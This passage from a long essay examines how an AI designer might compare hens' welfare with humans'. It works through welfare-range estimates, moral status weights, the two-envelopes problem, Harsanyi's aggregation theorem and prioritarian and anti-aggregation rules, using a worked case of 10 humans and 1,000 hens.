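| Neuron ratio, squared | 0.000007 | 0.0007 | F |

The two approaches overlap. Rethink Priorities' mixture gives some weight to neuron counts, and the bottom of its interval for chickens is close to the neuron ratio alone. The width of the interval therefore comes partly from disagreement about which method to use, and more research on hens might not narrow it much. With an exponent of about 0.19, the neuron formula also comes close to the ranges in Fischer's book, giving 0.33 for chickens.

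### How well the chicken estimate holds up

Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders and is more confident about broad comparisons. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that pigs, chickens, carp and salmon have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. That would put *w* above 0.1, on the side of option A. Rethink Priorities is 60% confident that the welfare ranges of the invertebrates in the table are within a factor of 100 of those of these vertebrates.

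Some results look odd, such as bees having a higher median than salmon. The team also finds this implausible, but did not change it because the intervals overlap heavily and the team knew of no principled way to correct it.

A more general problem is that the literature has many gaps and few findings that an animal lacks a trait. The reviewers also recorded each trait as present or absent, so a hen that looks after its chicks for some weeks gets the same mark for parental care as a human who raises a child for 18 years. Both problems could make the estimates too high. But the team treated missing data as a reason for lower estimates. It thinks a further discount of 25% to 50% might be reasonable, but not one of 90%.

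The animal estimates also assume hedonism, the view that only feelings make a life good. If friendship, knowledge or achievement count too, humans can have more welfare than their feelings alone would suggest. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism would lower the animal estimates by about two thirds at most, since feelings are a large part of welfare on almost any view. In the worked case, cutting 0.332 by two thirds leaves 0.11, and a further 50% discount for missing negative findings leaves 0.055. Option A would still win, by 5.5 to 5. But someone who thought these other goods made a human's welfare scale 100 times as long would cut 0.332 to 0.0033 and choose option F.

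*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far, but warns that many people rely on its numbers too confidently. Most of the project's models weight the same behavioral traits in different ways, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Replying to the critique *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, Fischer asked why we should expect other researchers doing the same work to find that chickens' pain is far milder than human pain. In *New Open Access Book*, he defends a looser claim than the table makes, that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones.

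Using the estimate in the worked case requires two further assumptions. The first is that the same share of each species' welfare range lies above neutral. This matters because a welfare range covers bad lives as well as good ones, whereas *w* compares only the part from neutral to best. Suppose a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50, and a hen's total range is a tenth as long. If the hen's runs from −5 to 5, *w* is 0.1 and option A wins. If it runs from −9 to 1, because hens can suffer much more than they can enjoy, *w* is only 0.02 and option F wins. If the hen's range were 0.332 times the human's, option F would win if less than about 7.5% of the hen's range lay above neutral.

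The same lopsided range would make relief from suffering more valuable. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a hen that moves from a cage, where it is half as badly off as a hen can be, to a barn, where it is a quarter as badly off. The move is worth 0.025 of a year of full human health per hen per year if the range runs from −5 to 5, and 0.045 if it runs from −9 to 1.

The second assumption is that options F and A affect everyone for the same period, such as a year, because welfare ranges compare beings at a given moment. If the numbers described whole lives, they would also have to account for how much longer humans live. For a hen that lives two years and a human who lives 80, the hen's weight relative to the human's would fall from 0.332 to 0.0083. The hens' gain would then be 0.83, and option F would win.

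A superintelligence makes a species' welfare range harder to define. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* limits the capacity for welfare to what normal members of a species can experience. It excludes a pig with a brain altered to feel pleasure beyond anything known, on the grounds that we can't learn the value of ordinary pigs from it. A designer who extrapolates hens into enhanced versions needs the same limit. Otherwise, the AI could assign real hens a wider welfare range because of feelings that only the enhanced versions could have.

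### Whether a unit of a hen's welfare matters less

A welfare range measures how much welfare a hen can have. Someone might accept that a hen's worst pain is a third as intense as a human's, and still hold that it matters less than a third as much because of the kind of being that feels it. This view requires a separate multiplier, the moral status weight. If *m* is the hen's weight and a human's is 1, the hens' gain becomes

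100 × *w* × *m*

With *w* at 0.332, option F wins if *m* is below 0.15.

The philosopher Peter Singer takes what Rethink Priorities calls the unitarian view, on which *m* is always 1, so the same amount of pain is equally bad for anyone who feels it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan takes the hierarchical view that some beings have higher moral status than others. Defenders of a hierarchy usually base it on mental abilities, such as self-awareness, autonomy, long-term planning and abstract thought, rather than on species as such.

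Kagan's case for unequal status draws on fairness. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Even a mouse that has everything a mouse could want probably has less welfare than most humans. If its welfare had the same claim on others as a human's, people would seem to be required, in fairness, to give up a great deal for contented mice. Kagan finds that absurd, and lower status for mice would explain why. A defender of equal status could answer that fairness depends on how well off each being is relative to what is possible for its kind, or could give up the idea that the worse off have priority.

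Status based on mental abilities also creates problems within our own species. Some humans have no more self-awareness or ability to plan than a pig does, and few people want to say that those humans' pain matters less. Kagan replies that having had the potential to become a person can raise a being's status, even if it never became one. That protects a human disabled by an accident of birth, but it bases their status on a life they never had. A hierarchy could also put humans below a more capable being, as Baum pointed out about votes.

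The same difference between humans and hens could be counted twice. If complex thought makes human feelings more intense, it has already lowered *w* for hens, and using it again to lower *m* needs a separate reason. Budolfson and Spears' exponent can hide this double counting. Squaring the neuron ratio could reflect a belief that hens feel very little, or that they feel somewhat more but their feelings matter less. An AI that receives only the final number can't tell which belief it reflects, so it can't correct the number properly when it learns more about hens.

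Rethink Priorities thinks the hierarchical view is very hard to defend, but accepts that anyone who holds it should discount the estimates. In a CEV, programmers would be making the kind of moral decision Yudkowsky wanted them to avoid whether they applied a discount or set *m* to 1. A designer might also choose a low *m* to win public support, in which case its value would depend on what voters would tolerate rather than on what hens are like.

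### The two-envelopes problem

A designer who can't decide between several values of *w* might average them, but the result can depend on whether the designer uses human units or hen units.

Suppose the designer thinks that 0.33 and 0.0026 are equally likely. The average value of a hen's scale is then about 0.166 in human units. The hens gain 16.6 and the humans lose 5, so option A wins.

With the same beliefs, the designer could instead use the hen's scale as the unit. If *w* is 0.33, a human's scale is worth about 3 hens' scales, and if *w* is 0.0026, it is worth about 385. The average is about 194. The hens gain 100 of these units and the humans lose 5 × 194, or about 970, so option F ranks higher.

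| Unit | Hens' average gain | Humans' average loss | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human's scale | 16.6 | 5 | A |
| A hen's scale | 100 | about 970 | F |

The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Someone holding $100 may reason that they should switch, because the other envelope has either $50 or $200, an average of $125. But the same reasoning would favor switching back.

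The two calculations for the hens conflict because the designer treats a different species' scale as known in each. With human units, the designer assumes that a human's scale has the same length on both hypotheses and only the hen's varies, while with hen units the designer assumes the reverse. The average of 1/*w* is higher than 1 divided by the average of *w* unless *w* is certain, so the hen-based calculation gives humans more weight.

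A designer could avoid the conflict by stating how long both scales would be on each hypothesis. Let a human's scale be 1 if *w* is 0.33, and *X* if *w* is 0.0026. Option A is better by 33 − 5, or 28, in the first case. In the second, it is worse by (5 − 0.26) × *X*, or 4.74 × *X*. The two cases are equally likely, so option A has the higher average if

28 > 4.74 × *X*, or *X* < 5.9

*X* is the intensity of a human's feelings under the neuron hypothesis divided by their intensity under the trait hypothesis. Using human units sets *X* to 1, and using hen units sets it to about 127. The answer changes when *X* reaches about 6.

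A good argument for keeping *X* at 1 is that people know their own pains directly but are uncertain about those of hens, so the human scale is the natural one to hold fixed. Learning that hens have fewer neurons wouldn't make a toothache hurt more. On this view, option A wins in the example. The argument is weaker if the hypotheses also disagree about human minds. One theory might imply that a large brain contains many centers of feeling, and that a human has far more experience than introspection reveals. The designer would then need a common measure for the two theories, which people's familiarity with their own pain doesn't provide.

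### Whether the comparison means anything

Some economists think that welfare comparisons between individuals have no objective basis, even among humans. Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, argues that we can't know how one person's report of being very happy relates to another's report of being hardly happier at all. People may use the same words for different feelings, and hens give no such reports to compare.

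*Welfare comparisons within and across species* (Browning 2022) explains why welfare is hard to compare between animals, using the example of someone who can spend money on either a lion or ten lungfish and wants to know which choice would raise welfare more. If one animal shows a larger change in behavior or stress hormones than another, its welfare may have changed more, or it may respond more strongly to the same change in feeling. The measurements fit both explanations, so to choose between them researchers have to make what Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Making Animal Welfare Comparisons* calls a "similarity assumption". They might assume that two animals have the same range of possible welfare, or that the same signs go with the same feelings in both.

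Such assumptions are reasonable for two hens of the same breed, whose bodies and nervous systems are nearly alike. They are weaker for a hen and a human, and weaker still for a human and a shrimp. This suggests that we should be less confident when comparing more distant species, but it doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless.

Whether human and animal welfare can be meaningfully compared depends partly on what welfare is. If it consists of feelings, one pain can be more intense than another even if nobody can measure the difference. If it is only an individual's ranking of outcomes, there may be no fact about how strongly a hen wants something compared with a human, because a ranking gives the order of preferences but not their strength. Skepticism about such comparisons is therefore more damaging to a procedure that adds up extrapolated preferences than to one that adds up pleasure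 and pain.

Hardly anyone doubts that a hen being boiled alive has more at stake than a diner who must wait a minute longer for lunch. Anyone who rejects this judgment should, for the same reasons, reject the judgment that torturing one person is worse for them than a mosquito bite is for another. Few designers would build an AI that couldn't make either judgment. But such extreme cases don't help much in the worked case, where the question is whether a hen's scale is worth more than 0.05.

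Davidson proposes a way to value harm without comparing welfare between species. If wind turbines raise bats' risk of death, the analyst works out the cost of offsetting this by lowering other risks to bats. This requires comparing only effects on the bats' own welfare. An AI could look for similar offsets in the worked case. If it found an option that put the humans at 0.79 and the hens at 0.4, the humans would do better than under option A and the hens equally well, so the AI could reject A without knowing *w*.

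This works only when someone finds an offset and provides it. Davidson applies his method to small changes in risk and rules it out for direct and certain harms, such as those to farm animals. Without an offset, the designer needs either a value of *w* or one of the bargaining rules that don't use a common unit.

### What a range of values still settles

Partial comparability, which the economist Amartya Sen developed for humans, is a middle ground between exact comparison and no comparison. The designer sets a range of permitted values for *w*, and the AI ranks one option above another only if the first is better for every value in the range.

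Rethink Priorities' interval for *w* for chickens is 0.002 to 0.869, so the hens' gain in the worked case is worth between 0.2 and 87. The humans' loss of 5 falls inside that range, so the uncertainty about *w* prevents the AI from ranking the options. But the AI could rank them if there were few enough or many enough hens. With 57 or fewer, their gain is below 5 even at the top of the interval, so option F is better. With more than 25,000, their gain is above 5 even at the bottom, so option A is better.

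The size of the humans' loss matters in the same way. If a superintelligence could make up for most of what the 10 humans give up, so that each lost only 0.01 under option A, the hens' gain would only need to exceed 0.1, and it is at least 0.2 across the whole interval. Option A is also better under the neuron ratio of 0.0026, although option F is still better under the squared ratio. Researchers who disagree by a factor of more than 100 about how much a hen can feel could therefore agree on what the AI should do.

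The AI doesn't need *w* for choices that affect only hens, or when one option is better for both species. For other choices, it may have to act without a ranking. If it leaves things as they are whenever it can't rank two options, hens that start under option F and humans that start under option A will stay under those options.

A designer can settle more cases by narrowing the range, but has to justify the narrower limits. Allowing only values within a factor of ten of a human's range would settle the worked case in favor of option A, while allowing only neuron ratios with an exponent of 1 or more would settle it in favor of option F.

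## Adding up welfare across species

Even an AI that knew exactly how long a hen's welfare scale is would need a rule for combining the hens' welfare with the humans'. The comparisons so far have added gains and subtracted losses. Other rules give extra weight to whoever is worst off, and under some of them a hen's short scale counts in its favor. The rules are easiest to compare when the choice doesn't affect who exists, so suppose the same 10 humans and 1,000 hens live under options F and A.

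### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that could lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. A common version has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. That is, every outcome has a utility for the individual, who always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
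2. Society's ranking of lotteries, which here is the AI's ranking, also follows expected utility theory.
3. The AI's ranking respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI ranks them equally. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the AI ranks the first higher.

It follows that the AI's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

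*W* = *a*<sub>1</sub> × *u*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> × *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub> × *u*<sub>n</sub>

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the first individual's utility and *a*<sub>1</sub> is a positive multiplier. By the third premise, the AI's ranking can depend only on each individual's average utility. A coin toss between F and A gives every individual the average of its utilities under the two options. By the second premise, the AI must value the toss at the average of its own utilities for F and A. Averaging every individual's utilities must therefore also average the AI's utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

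The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose the AI has one nest box for two hens that want it equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the box to one of them. But if the AI regards the two outcomes as equally good, expected utility theory requires it to rank the toss no higher than either outcome. In the human case, a defender of the premise can reply that people care about fair treatment, so unfairness already lowers their utilities. Hens presumably don't care how the AI chooses between them, so the designer has to decide whether unfairness is bad when no hen minds it.

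### The multipliers

Harsanyi's premises don't determine the multipliers. If each individual's utility is its welfare on its own scale, and the multiplier is 1 for each human and *a* for each hen, then moving from option F to option A changes the total by 100 × *a* − 5. An AI can satisfy all three premises by setting *a* to 1, which makes option A better, or to one millionth, which makes option F better.

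Harsanyi favored equal multipliers for people once their utilities are on a common scale. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and picks whatever is best on average. If society includes the hens, the observer has a 99% chance of being a hen. The thought experiment gives a reason to set *a* equal to *w*, but it doesn't help find *w*, because the observer can't choose without already knowing how a hen's best life compares with a human's.

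Species also matters to the third premise, because "everyone" could mean only the humans, as under indirect inclusion. If "everyone" includes the hens, making one hen better off must improve the outcome, provided no human objects. The designer has therefore already decided who has standing before the theorem applies.

### Whether animals satisfy the premises

To satisfy the first premise, a hen would need preferences over every lottery the AI might consider, including gambles between a nest box today and slaughter next spring. Real hens have no preferences about most of these, and the preferences they do have can change within an hour.

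Humans don't fit the premise well either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe systematic departures from expected utility theory, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. They add that people may have values they can't trade off against each other, and that rationality doesn't require following the theory. Extrapolation could remove the mistakes, but even after a thousand years of thought, a person might still find some values impossible to compare.

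A designer can avoid relying on a hen's preferences by replacing "prefers" with "is better for", so that an observer judges which lottery is better for the hen. The first premise then becomes a claim about how to take risks on the hen's behalf. For example, the observer must decide whether a guaranteed welfare of 0.35 is as good for the hen as an even chance of 0.3 or 0.4. A cautious observer might think the guaranteed outcome is better.

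Everyone must also use the same probabilities. Suppose a hen wants the farmer to open a gate because she expects grain in the field behind it, while the farmer wants to open it because he knows the field is empty. They agree about the gate only because the hen is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason for the AI to open it. Extrapolation helps because it would give everyone the same facts.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive an additive rule from weaker assumptions in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. In their motivating example, the choice affects only Bob, whose welfare is equally likely to be 1 or 7 under one prospect and 1 or 9 under the other. Bob is at least as likely to reach any given level under the second prospect, so it is better for him, even though he would do worse under it in one of the two possible states of the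 world. Applied to a hen, this principle requires only that better chances of reaching every welfare level are better for the hen, so nobody has to find out how the hen would weigh risks.

### Objections to using the theorem for alignment

Harsanyi's result suggests aligning an AI with a population by learning everyone's utilities, choosing the multipliers and maximizing the weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference aggregation as a target for AI. They argue that the preferences people express may not match their welfare or what is morally acceptable, that finding the best outcome for everyone's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and that people would have an incentive to misstate what they want.

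Extrapolation is meant to deal with the first problem, and an AI that read preferences directly from minds might avoid the third. A campaigner or an egg producer who speaks for hens can exaggerate the hens' wishes, which the hens can't do themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that people with a stake in its role have negotiated. This suits a human society with many different values. It is harder to extend to hens because they can't negotiate. Somebody would have to represent them and would need some idea of how much weight to give their interests.

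Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree with Seth Baum that combining people's views doesn't spare designers from making moral decisions. Combining views "merely relocates" those decisions, and can hide them inside a trained model. For example, an AI that had learned a multiplier of 0.04 for hens from human feedback would choose option F in the worked case, and no one inspecting the choice could tell whether the multiplier reflected evidence about hens, indifference to them or an accident of the training data.

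### Rules for several species at once

Budolfson and Spears, who proposed the neuron formula, have worked with the economist Stéphane Zuber on a general theory of welfare rules for several species. Their paper, *Separable Social Welfare Evaluation for Multi-Species Populations*, which Zuber's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists as work in progress, derives several families of rules from different sets of axioms. The most important axiom concerns separability.

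*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines separability for populations in general. Let *X* and *Y* be two possible populations and *Z* a group that is the same in both outcomes. A ranking is separable if

*X* + *Z* is better than *Y* + *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*

Under separability, a group unaffected by a choice makes no difference to how the options are ranked. Species-level separability applies this condition to whole species. If a choice affects only hens, the ranking must not depend on how well humans or salmon are doing.

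The axiom applies only to species whose welfare stays the same, so it is compatible with species affecting each other. If helping foxes harms rabbits, the AI must count both effects.

If an AI weights welfare by rank, its choice between two options can depend on the welfare of beings that neither option affects. Suppose it multiplies the welfare of the best-off being by 1, the next by 3, the next by 5 and so on, to give more weight to those lower down. In a group of 10 humans and two hens, it can raise the welfare of the worse-off hen by 0.1 or the better-off hen by 0.2, without changing anyone's rank. If the humans are all worse off than both hens, the hens' multipliers are 1 and 3, and the AI helps the worse-off hen, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If the humans are all better off than both hens, the hens' multipliers are 21 and 23, and the AI helps the better-off hen, because 4.2 is more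 than 2.3.

Budolfson, Spears and Zuber find it implausible that choices affecting some species should depend on the welfare of unaffected individuals in others, partly because the level of welfare in a good life differs greatly between species. An AI with such a non-separable rule might have to estimate the welfare of every ant before choosing between two kinds of henhouse.

If the ranking is also separable between individuals, and small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps, it takes an additive form. Writing *h* for a human's welfare and *c* for a hen's, the total is

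*W* = sum of *g*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) + sum of *g*<sub>hen</sub>(*c*) + …

with one sum for each species. Each function *g* converts an individual's welfare into its contribution to the total. Budolfson, Spears and Zuber call this family generalized total utilitarianism. It allows different functions for different species, so separability alone doesn't require the AI to treat a hen's welfare like a human's.

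Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, use a version that keeps the empirical and moral parts apart. With *w* for the length of the hen's scale and *m* for its moral status weight, each hen contributes

*m* × *g*(*w* × *c*)

They also allow an extra weight for a particular animal. If *g* leaves welfare unchanged, the rule is a plain sum. If *g* subtracts a fixed amount for each member of a species, the ranking stays the same as long as the population doesn't change. If *g* rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, the rule gives priority to the worse off.

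Additivity also has critics. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) calls separability a "rather heavy-handed" assumption that economists find convenient but rarely justify. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a more specific reason to reject it. Inequality is a relation between individuals, so how well other beings are doing always matters.

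The dispute between additive and egalitarian rules may have little effect on decisions about a few members of a very large population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that when enough individuals are unaffected by a choice, various egalitarian rules rank the options in nearly the same way as an additive rule that gives priority to the worse off. Earth has about 10<sup>19</sup> soil arthropods, so if they count at all, most choices about humans and hens would leave a very large population unaffected.

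### One weight for a species

Economists have often used a simpler rule that applies a single moral status weight between 0 and 1 to all animal welfare. In *Animal welfare*, Espinosa and Treich (2021) build on a 1992 model by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson in which humans eat animals. Espinosa and Treich find that a higher weight on animals raises the best level of meat consumption if and only if the animals' lives are worth living.

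A small invented example shows why. Suppose that the *n*th farmed hen brings humans a net benefit of 1 − *n*/100, which falls as people get more chicken than they want. Each hen's own welfare is *u*, and the weight on it is *m*. Adding hens improves the total until

1 − *n*/100 + *m* × *u* = 0, or *n* = 100 × (1 + *m* × *u*)

If hens have no weight, the best number is 100. With *m* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.4, it rises to 120, because each extra hen's life counts as a benefit. With *u* at −0.4, it falls to 80. Greater concern for hens can thus lead an AI to farm more of them. This result requires the AI to treat adding a good life as an improvement. The worked case doesn't need that assumption, because its population is fixed.

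Whether farmed hens have good lives is partly a question of fact, but people's answers may depend on how often they eat meat. In Espinosa and Treich's survey for the same paper, frequent meat eaters were more likely than others to believe that farm animals' lives are worth living. Experts on farm animals were also more likely to believe this, so the belief isn't necessarily self-serving.

In their later study, Espinosa and Treich asked a representative sample of 1,526 French people how governments should weigh animal suffering. Participants could choose no consideration, consideration only because animal suffering upsets some humans, or direct consideration at one of four levels. About 93% chose direct consideration, and most wanted animal suffering to count at least as much as an equal amount of human suffering. Of those asked to compare a cow with a chicken, 88.2% wanted equal suffering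 to count equally.

These answers support setting *m* at 1 or above, though they don't measure how much a hen can suffer. They also contrast with the sinking-boat experiments, in which most adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs. The survey was about equal amounts of suffering, whereas the experiments were about whose life to save. People may also be more generous to animals in a survey about public policy than when they picture a drowning person.

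The same survey asked about double counting. Given that animals count directly, 82.8% of respondents wanted to include humans' concern for them as well.

Governments haven't yet had to choose such a rule. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews 73 publications and reports that practical policy evaluations don't use social welfare functions, the economists' name for these rules. Assessments of animal welfare policies usually describe the effects on animals in words or measure them in non-monetary units, leaving officials to weigh those effects against monetary costs.

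### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. One simple way to apply it is to take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding, because the square root rises quickly near zero and more slowly after that.

In the worked case, use the neuron ratio of 0.0026 for *w*. The plain sum then favors option F, since the hens gain 0.26 and the humans lose 5. With square roots, the hens' gain under option A is

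1,000 × (√(0.0026 × 0.4) − √(0.0026 × 0.3)) ≈ 4.3

and the humans' loss is

10 × (√0.8 − √0.3) ≈ 3.5

so option A wins. The hens' short scale has two opposite effects. It makes a gain of 0.1 on the hen's scale tiny in human units, but it also makes every hen look extremely badly off. A hen at 0.3 of its own scale is at 0.0008 of a human's, far below the humans even under option A. Each unit of welfare that goes to a hen therefore counts about 24 times as much as a unit taken from a human.

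Other degrees of priority give different thresholds. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which concerns training AI on feedback from several people, describes a family of rules with one adjustable number, *α*. For positive *α*, the AI adds up *u*<sup>α</sup>/*α* for each individual, where *u* is the individual's welfare in common units. Setting *α* to 1 gives the plain sum, and lower values give more priority to the worse off. When *α* is 0, the AI adds up the logarithm of each individual's welfare instead.

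| *α* | What the AI adds up | Option A wins if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welfare | *w* > 0.05 |
| 1/2 | Square root of welfare | *w* > 0.0017 |
| 1/4 | Fourth root of welfare | *w* > 0.000002 |
| 0 | Logarithm of welfare | *w* has any value above 0 |

The pattern arises because the hens' gain is proportional to *w*<sup>α</sup>. When *w* is 0.0026, their short welfare scale shrinks the gain by a factor of 385 under the plain sum (*α* = 1), but only by a factor of about 20 under the square root (*α* = 0.5). At *α* = 0, the length of the scale has no effect, so the AI could ignore all the research on welfare ranges. If *α* is negative, *w*<sup>α</sup> grows as *w* shrinks, so evidence that hens feel less would make the AI give them more weight.

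As *α* falls without limit, the rule gives priority to the worst off and uses the welfare of others only to break ties. Hens are the worst off under both options on the neuron scale, and option A is better for them, so option A wins. It would win even if there were only one hen, since the number of individuals matters only when there is a tie. If the population also included springtails with slightly positive welfare on a much shorter scale, the AI would help the springtails before hens or humans.

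The effect reverses for lives below neutral. If a human and a hen are each halfway from neutral to the worst life possible for their kind, and the hen's range is again 0.0026 times as long as the human's, the human is at −0.5 and the hen at −0.0013. A priority rule would then treat the human as far worse off. Negative numbers have no real square roots, so a designer who thinks many hens have bad lives needs a different formula.

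Priority rules also require more knowledge than adding does. For a fixed population, comparing sums requires only the gains and losses, so overstating a hen's welfare by the same amount under both options doesn't change which sum is larger. A priority rule also requires the level of welfare, as Browning points out about welfare functions that cover several species. If the hens in the worked case were really at 0.6 under option F and 0.7 under option A, each would still gain 0.1, but on the neuron scale the square-root rule would now value their combined gain at 3.2 and favor option F.

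The square root also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose one option would put every human at 0.55 and every hen at 0.35 for certain. A coin toss between F and A gives each of them the same average welfare, so if utility equals welfare, everyone is indifferent between the two. Yet on the neuron scale, the certain option has a square-root total of 37.6, while the toss averages 37.3. The AI would therefore rank the certain option higher, which violates the Pareto condition. A prioritarian could instead apply the square root to each being's average prospects, but that breaks the second premise, as Diamond's fair coin does.

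### Whether animals have a claim as the worst off

In *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*, Pacheco Faria (2014) argues that anyone who accepts equality or priority for humans must also apply it to animals. In *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, she adds that most animals have lives below neutral welfare, so people should transfer substantial resources to them. Her argument doesn't depend on animals having short welfare scales, because a hen in constant pain is badly off by its own standards too.

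Kagan finds such transfers absurd, as his argument about contented mice shows. If animals had equal status with people, he writes, people might have to leave out expensive cheese for mice and carrots for rabbits.

Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, doubts that equal status has this practical result. Humans can probably suffer more than mice, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse. People can also usually do much more good for a human than for a mouse, a point Crummett takes from Brouwer and van der Deijl. A modest priority for the worse off would rarely outweigh such a large difference in benefits. Neither argument applies to the worked case, where no human is suffering and the 1,000 small gains are enough for the square-root rule to favor the hens.

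Kagan may have in mind a less practical objection, that the gap between mice and humans isn't unfair. Crummett answers with elves, who in fantasy stories have minds much like ours but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, humans and elves have about the same status, so humans should have a strong claim to compensation for their shorter lives, but readers of the stories don't think they do. Crummett suggests that people care less about inequality when it comes from nature than when someone causes it. If people are right to care less about natural inequality, the gap between humans and mice isn't unfair either, even if they have equal status. If people are wrong, their intuition about mice is no more reliable than their intuition about elves.

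### Measuring each being against its own potential

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne accepts that equality applies to animals but would equalize "fortune", meaning welfare relative to a being's cognitive capacities. On this view, a mouse that has nearly everything a mouse can have is fortunate, and equality doesn't require giving it more. In the worked case, hens at 0.3 of their own scale are as fortunate as humans at 0.3 of theirs.

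The effect on the choice depends on how the AI treats the length of each species' scale. If it treats all the scales as equally long, taking the square root of each being's position on its own scale and then adding, the hens gain 85, the humans lose 3.5, and option A wins by more than before. If it multiplies each hen's square root by *w* before adding, option A wins only if *w* is above 0.041, close to the plain sum's 0.05. Moving *w* outside the square root removes the extra priority hens received for having a short scale, but still gives a hen at 0.1 of its potential a stronger claim than a hen at 0.9.

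Pacheco Faria objects that Vallentyne's measure would also apply to humans. A person with a severe cognitive disability would count as fortunate at a level of welfare that others would find very low, and so have a weaker claim to help. Using the species' typical potential instead of the individual's would avoid this, but then the designer has to explain why species membership should matter.

In *Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey and Christy Leppanen also argue against dividing welfare by each species' capacities. They would consider individual preferences and what different beings specialize in. According to Dusel and Wieck, Fleurbaey and Leppanen think that counting only feelings favors humans, because mental states may matter less to other species. An AI that followed their approach would have to learn what each animal wants, which raises all the difficulties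 of extrapolating a hen's preferences.

Another way to use potential is to set a threshold for each species, such as the level Kyllönen proposes in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, at which a member of the species counts as flourishing. Suppose this level is halfway up each scale, and the AI minimizes the total shortfall below it. Option A raises the humans' shortfall from 0 to 2 and cuts the hens' by 100 × *w*, so the AI chooses it if *w* is above 0.02. This cutoff for *w* is lower than the plain sum's because the humans' fall from 0.8 to 0.5 no longer counts.

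### Lower status or a narrower principle

Kagan defends a hierarchy of status in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* and would build it into the principle of fairness. According to the abstract of his chapter *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, an animal has a weaker claim than a person at the same level of welfare. He admits that a priority rule modified in this way has unsolved problems.

In the worked case, multiplying the hens' square-root gain by a status weight *m* gives 4.3 × *m* on the neuron scale, so an *m* just below 0.8 is enough to restore option F. On the longer trait-based scale of 0.332, *m* has to be below about 0.07. Multiplying the value of a benefit has no effect under a rule that always helps the worst off first, because the AI then considers only who is lowest. Under that rule, status would have to change how badly off a hen counts as being.

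Someone could also limit equality to members of a society. A reader commenting on Pacheco Faria's post argues that justice concerns how people share the benefits and burdens of cooperation, and that animals don't take part in that cooperation. She replies that many animals take part against their will, since people force them to bear some of its burdens. Her reply clearly applies to laying hens, but not to ants in an untouched forest.

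The remaining reply is to give up equality and priority and add up welfare without weighting it. Animals would then get no extra weight for being worse off, but neither would poor people. A designer who still wants to favor the worst-off humans could confine priority to humans, but that requires treating species as morally important in itself. A survey by Espinosa and Treich offers some support for such a difference. They asked about a policy that would slightly lower the welfare of the happiest animal and raise that of the least happy, with a small gain in total welfare. Only 37.8% of respondents called it desirable, and 49% thought it neither desirable nor undesirable.

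Crummett's explanation of the elf case suggests a narrower principle, which gives priority only when someone has caused the disadvantage. This would exclude wild mice and most insects but still include caged hens, because people bred and caged them.

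## When many small animal interests compete with a few large human ones

If *w* is 0.332, the trait-based estimate, option A gives the 1,000 hens in the worked case a total gain of 33 and the 10 humans a total loss of 5. But each hen gains only 0.033, while each human loses 0.5, about 15 times as much. Adding up welfare ignores this difference, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Some philosophers think the number of individuals on each side should matter less, or not at all, when each individual on one side has far more at stake.

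### The case against adding

John Taurek made the most radical version of this argument in 1977. He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one man, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, because none of the six stands to lose more than one life. Similarly, no hen gains 33 under option A.

Henning (2023) describes a wider group of critics who reject any appeal to the combined good of several people. Some of them also deny that we ought to save the greater number. T. M. Scanlon starts from the less extreme view that we should be able to justify a principle to each person separately, which means comparing one person's objection with another's. An AI that made only such comparisons would weigh one hen's 0.033 against one human's 0.5 and choose option F, whether there were 1,000 hens or a billion.

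Strict pairwise comparison is hard to accept even when only humans are affected, because an AI that always satisfied the strongest single claim would save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis. Scanlon himself allows numbers to count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

### A chain of small trades

Defenders of adding, such as Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit, reply that nobody can consistently add large harms but refuse to add small ones. Their best-known argument is a chain of comparisons that each seem easy to accept. In the version below, each step halves the loss, measured in human units, and triples the number of individuals who suffer it.

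| | Individuals | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the humans under option A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
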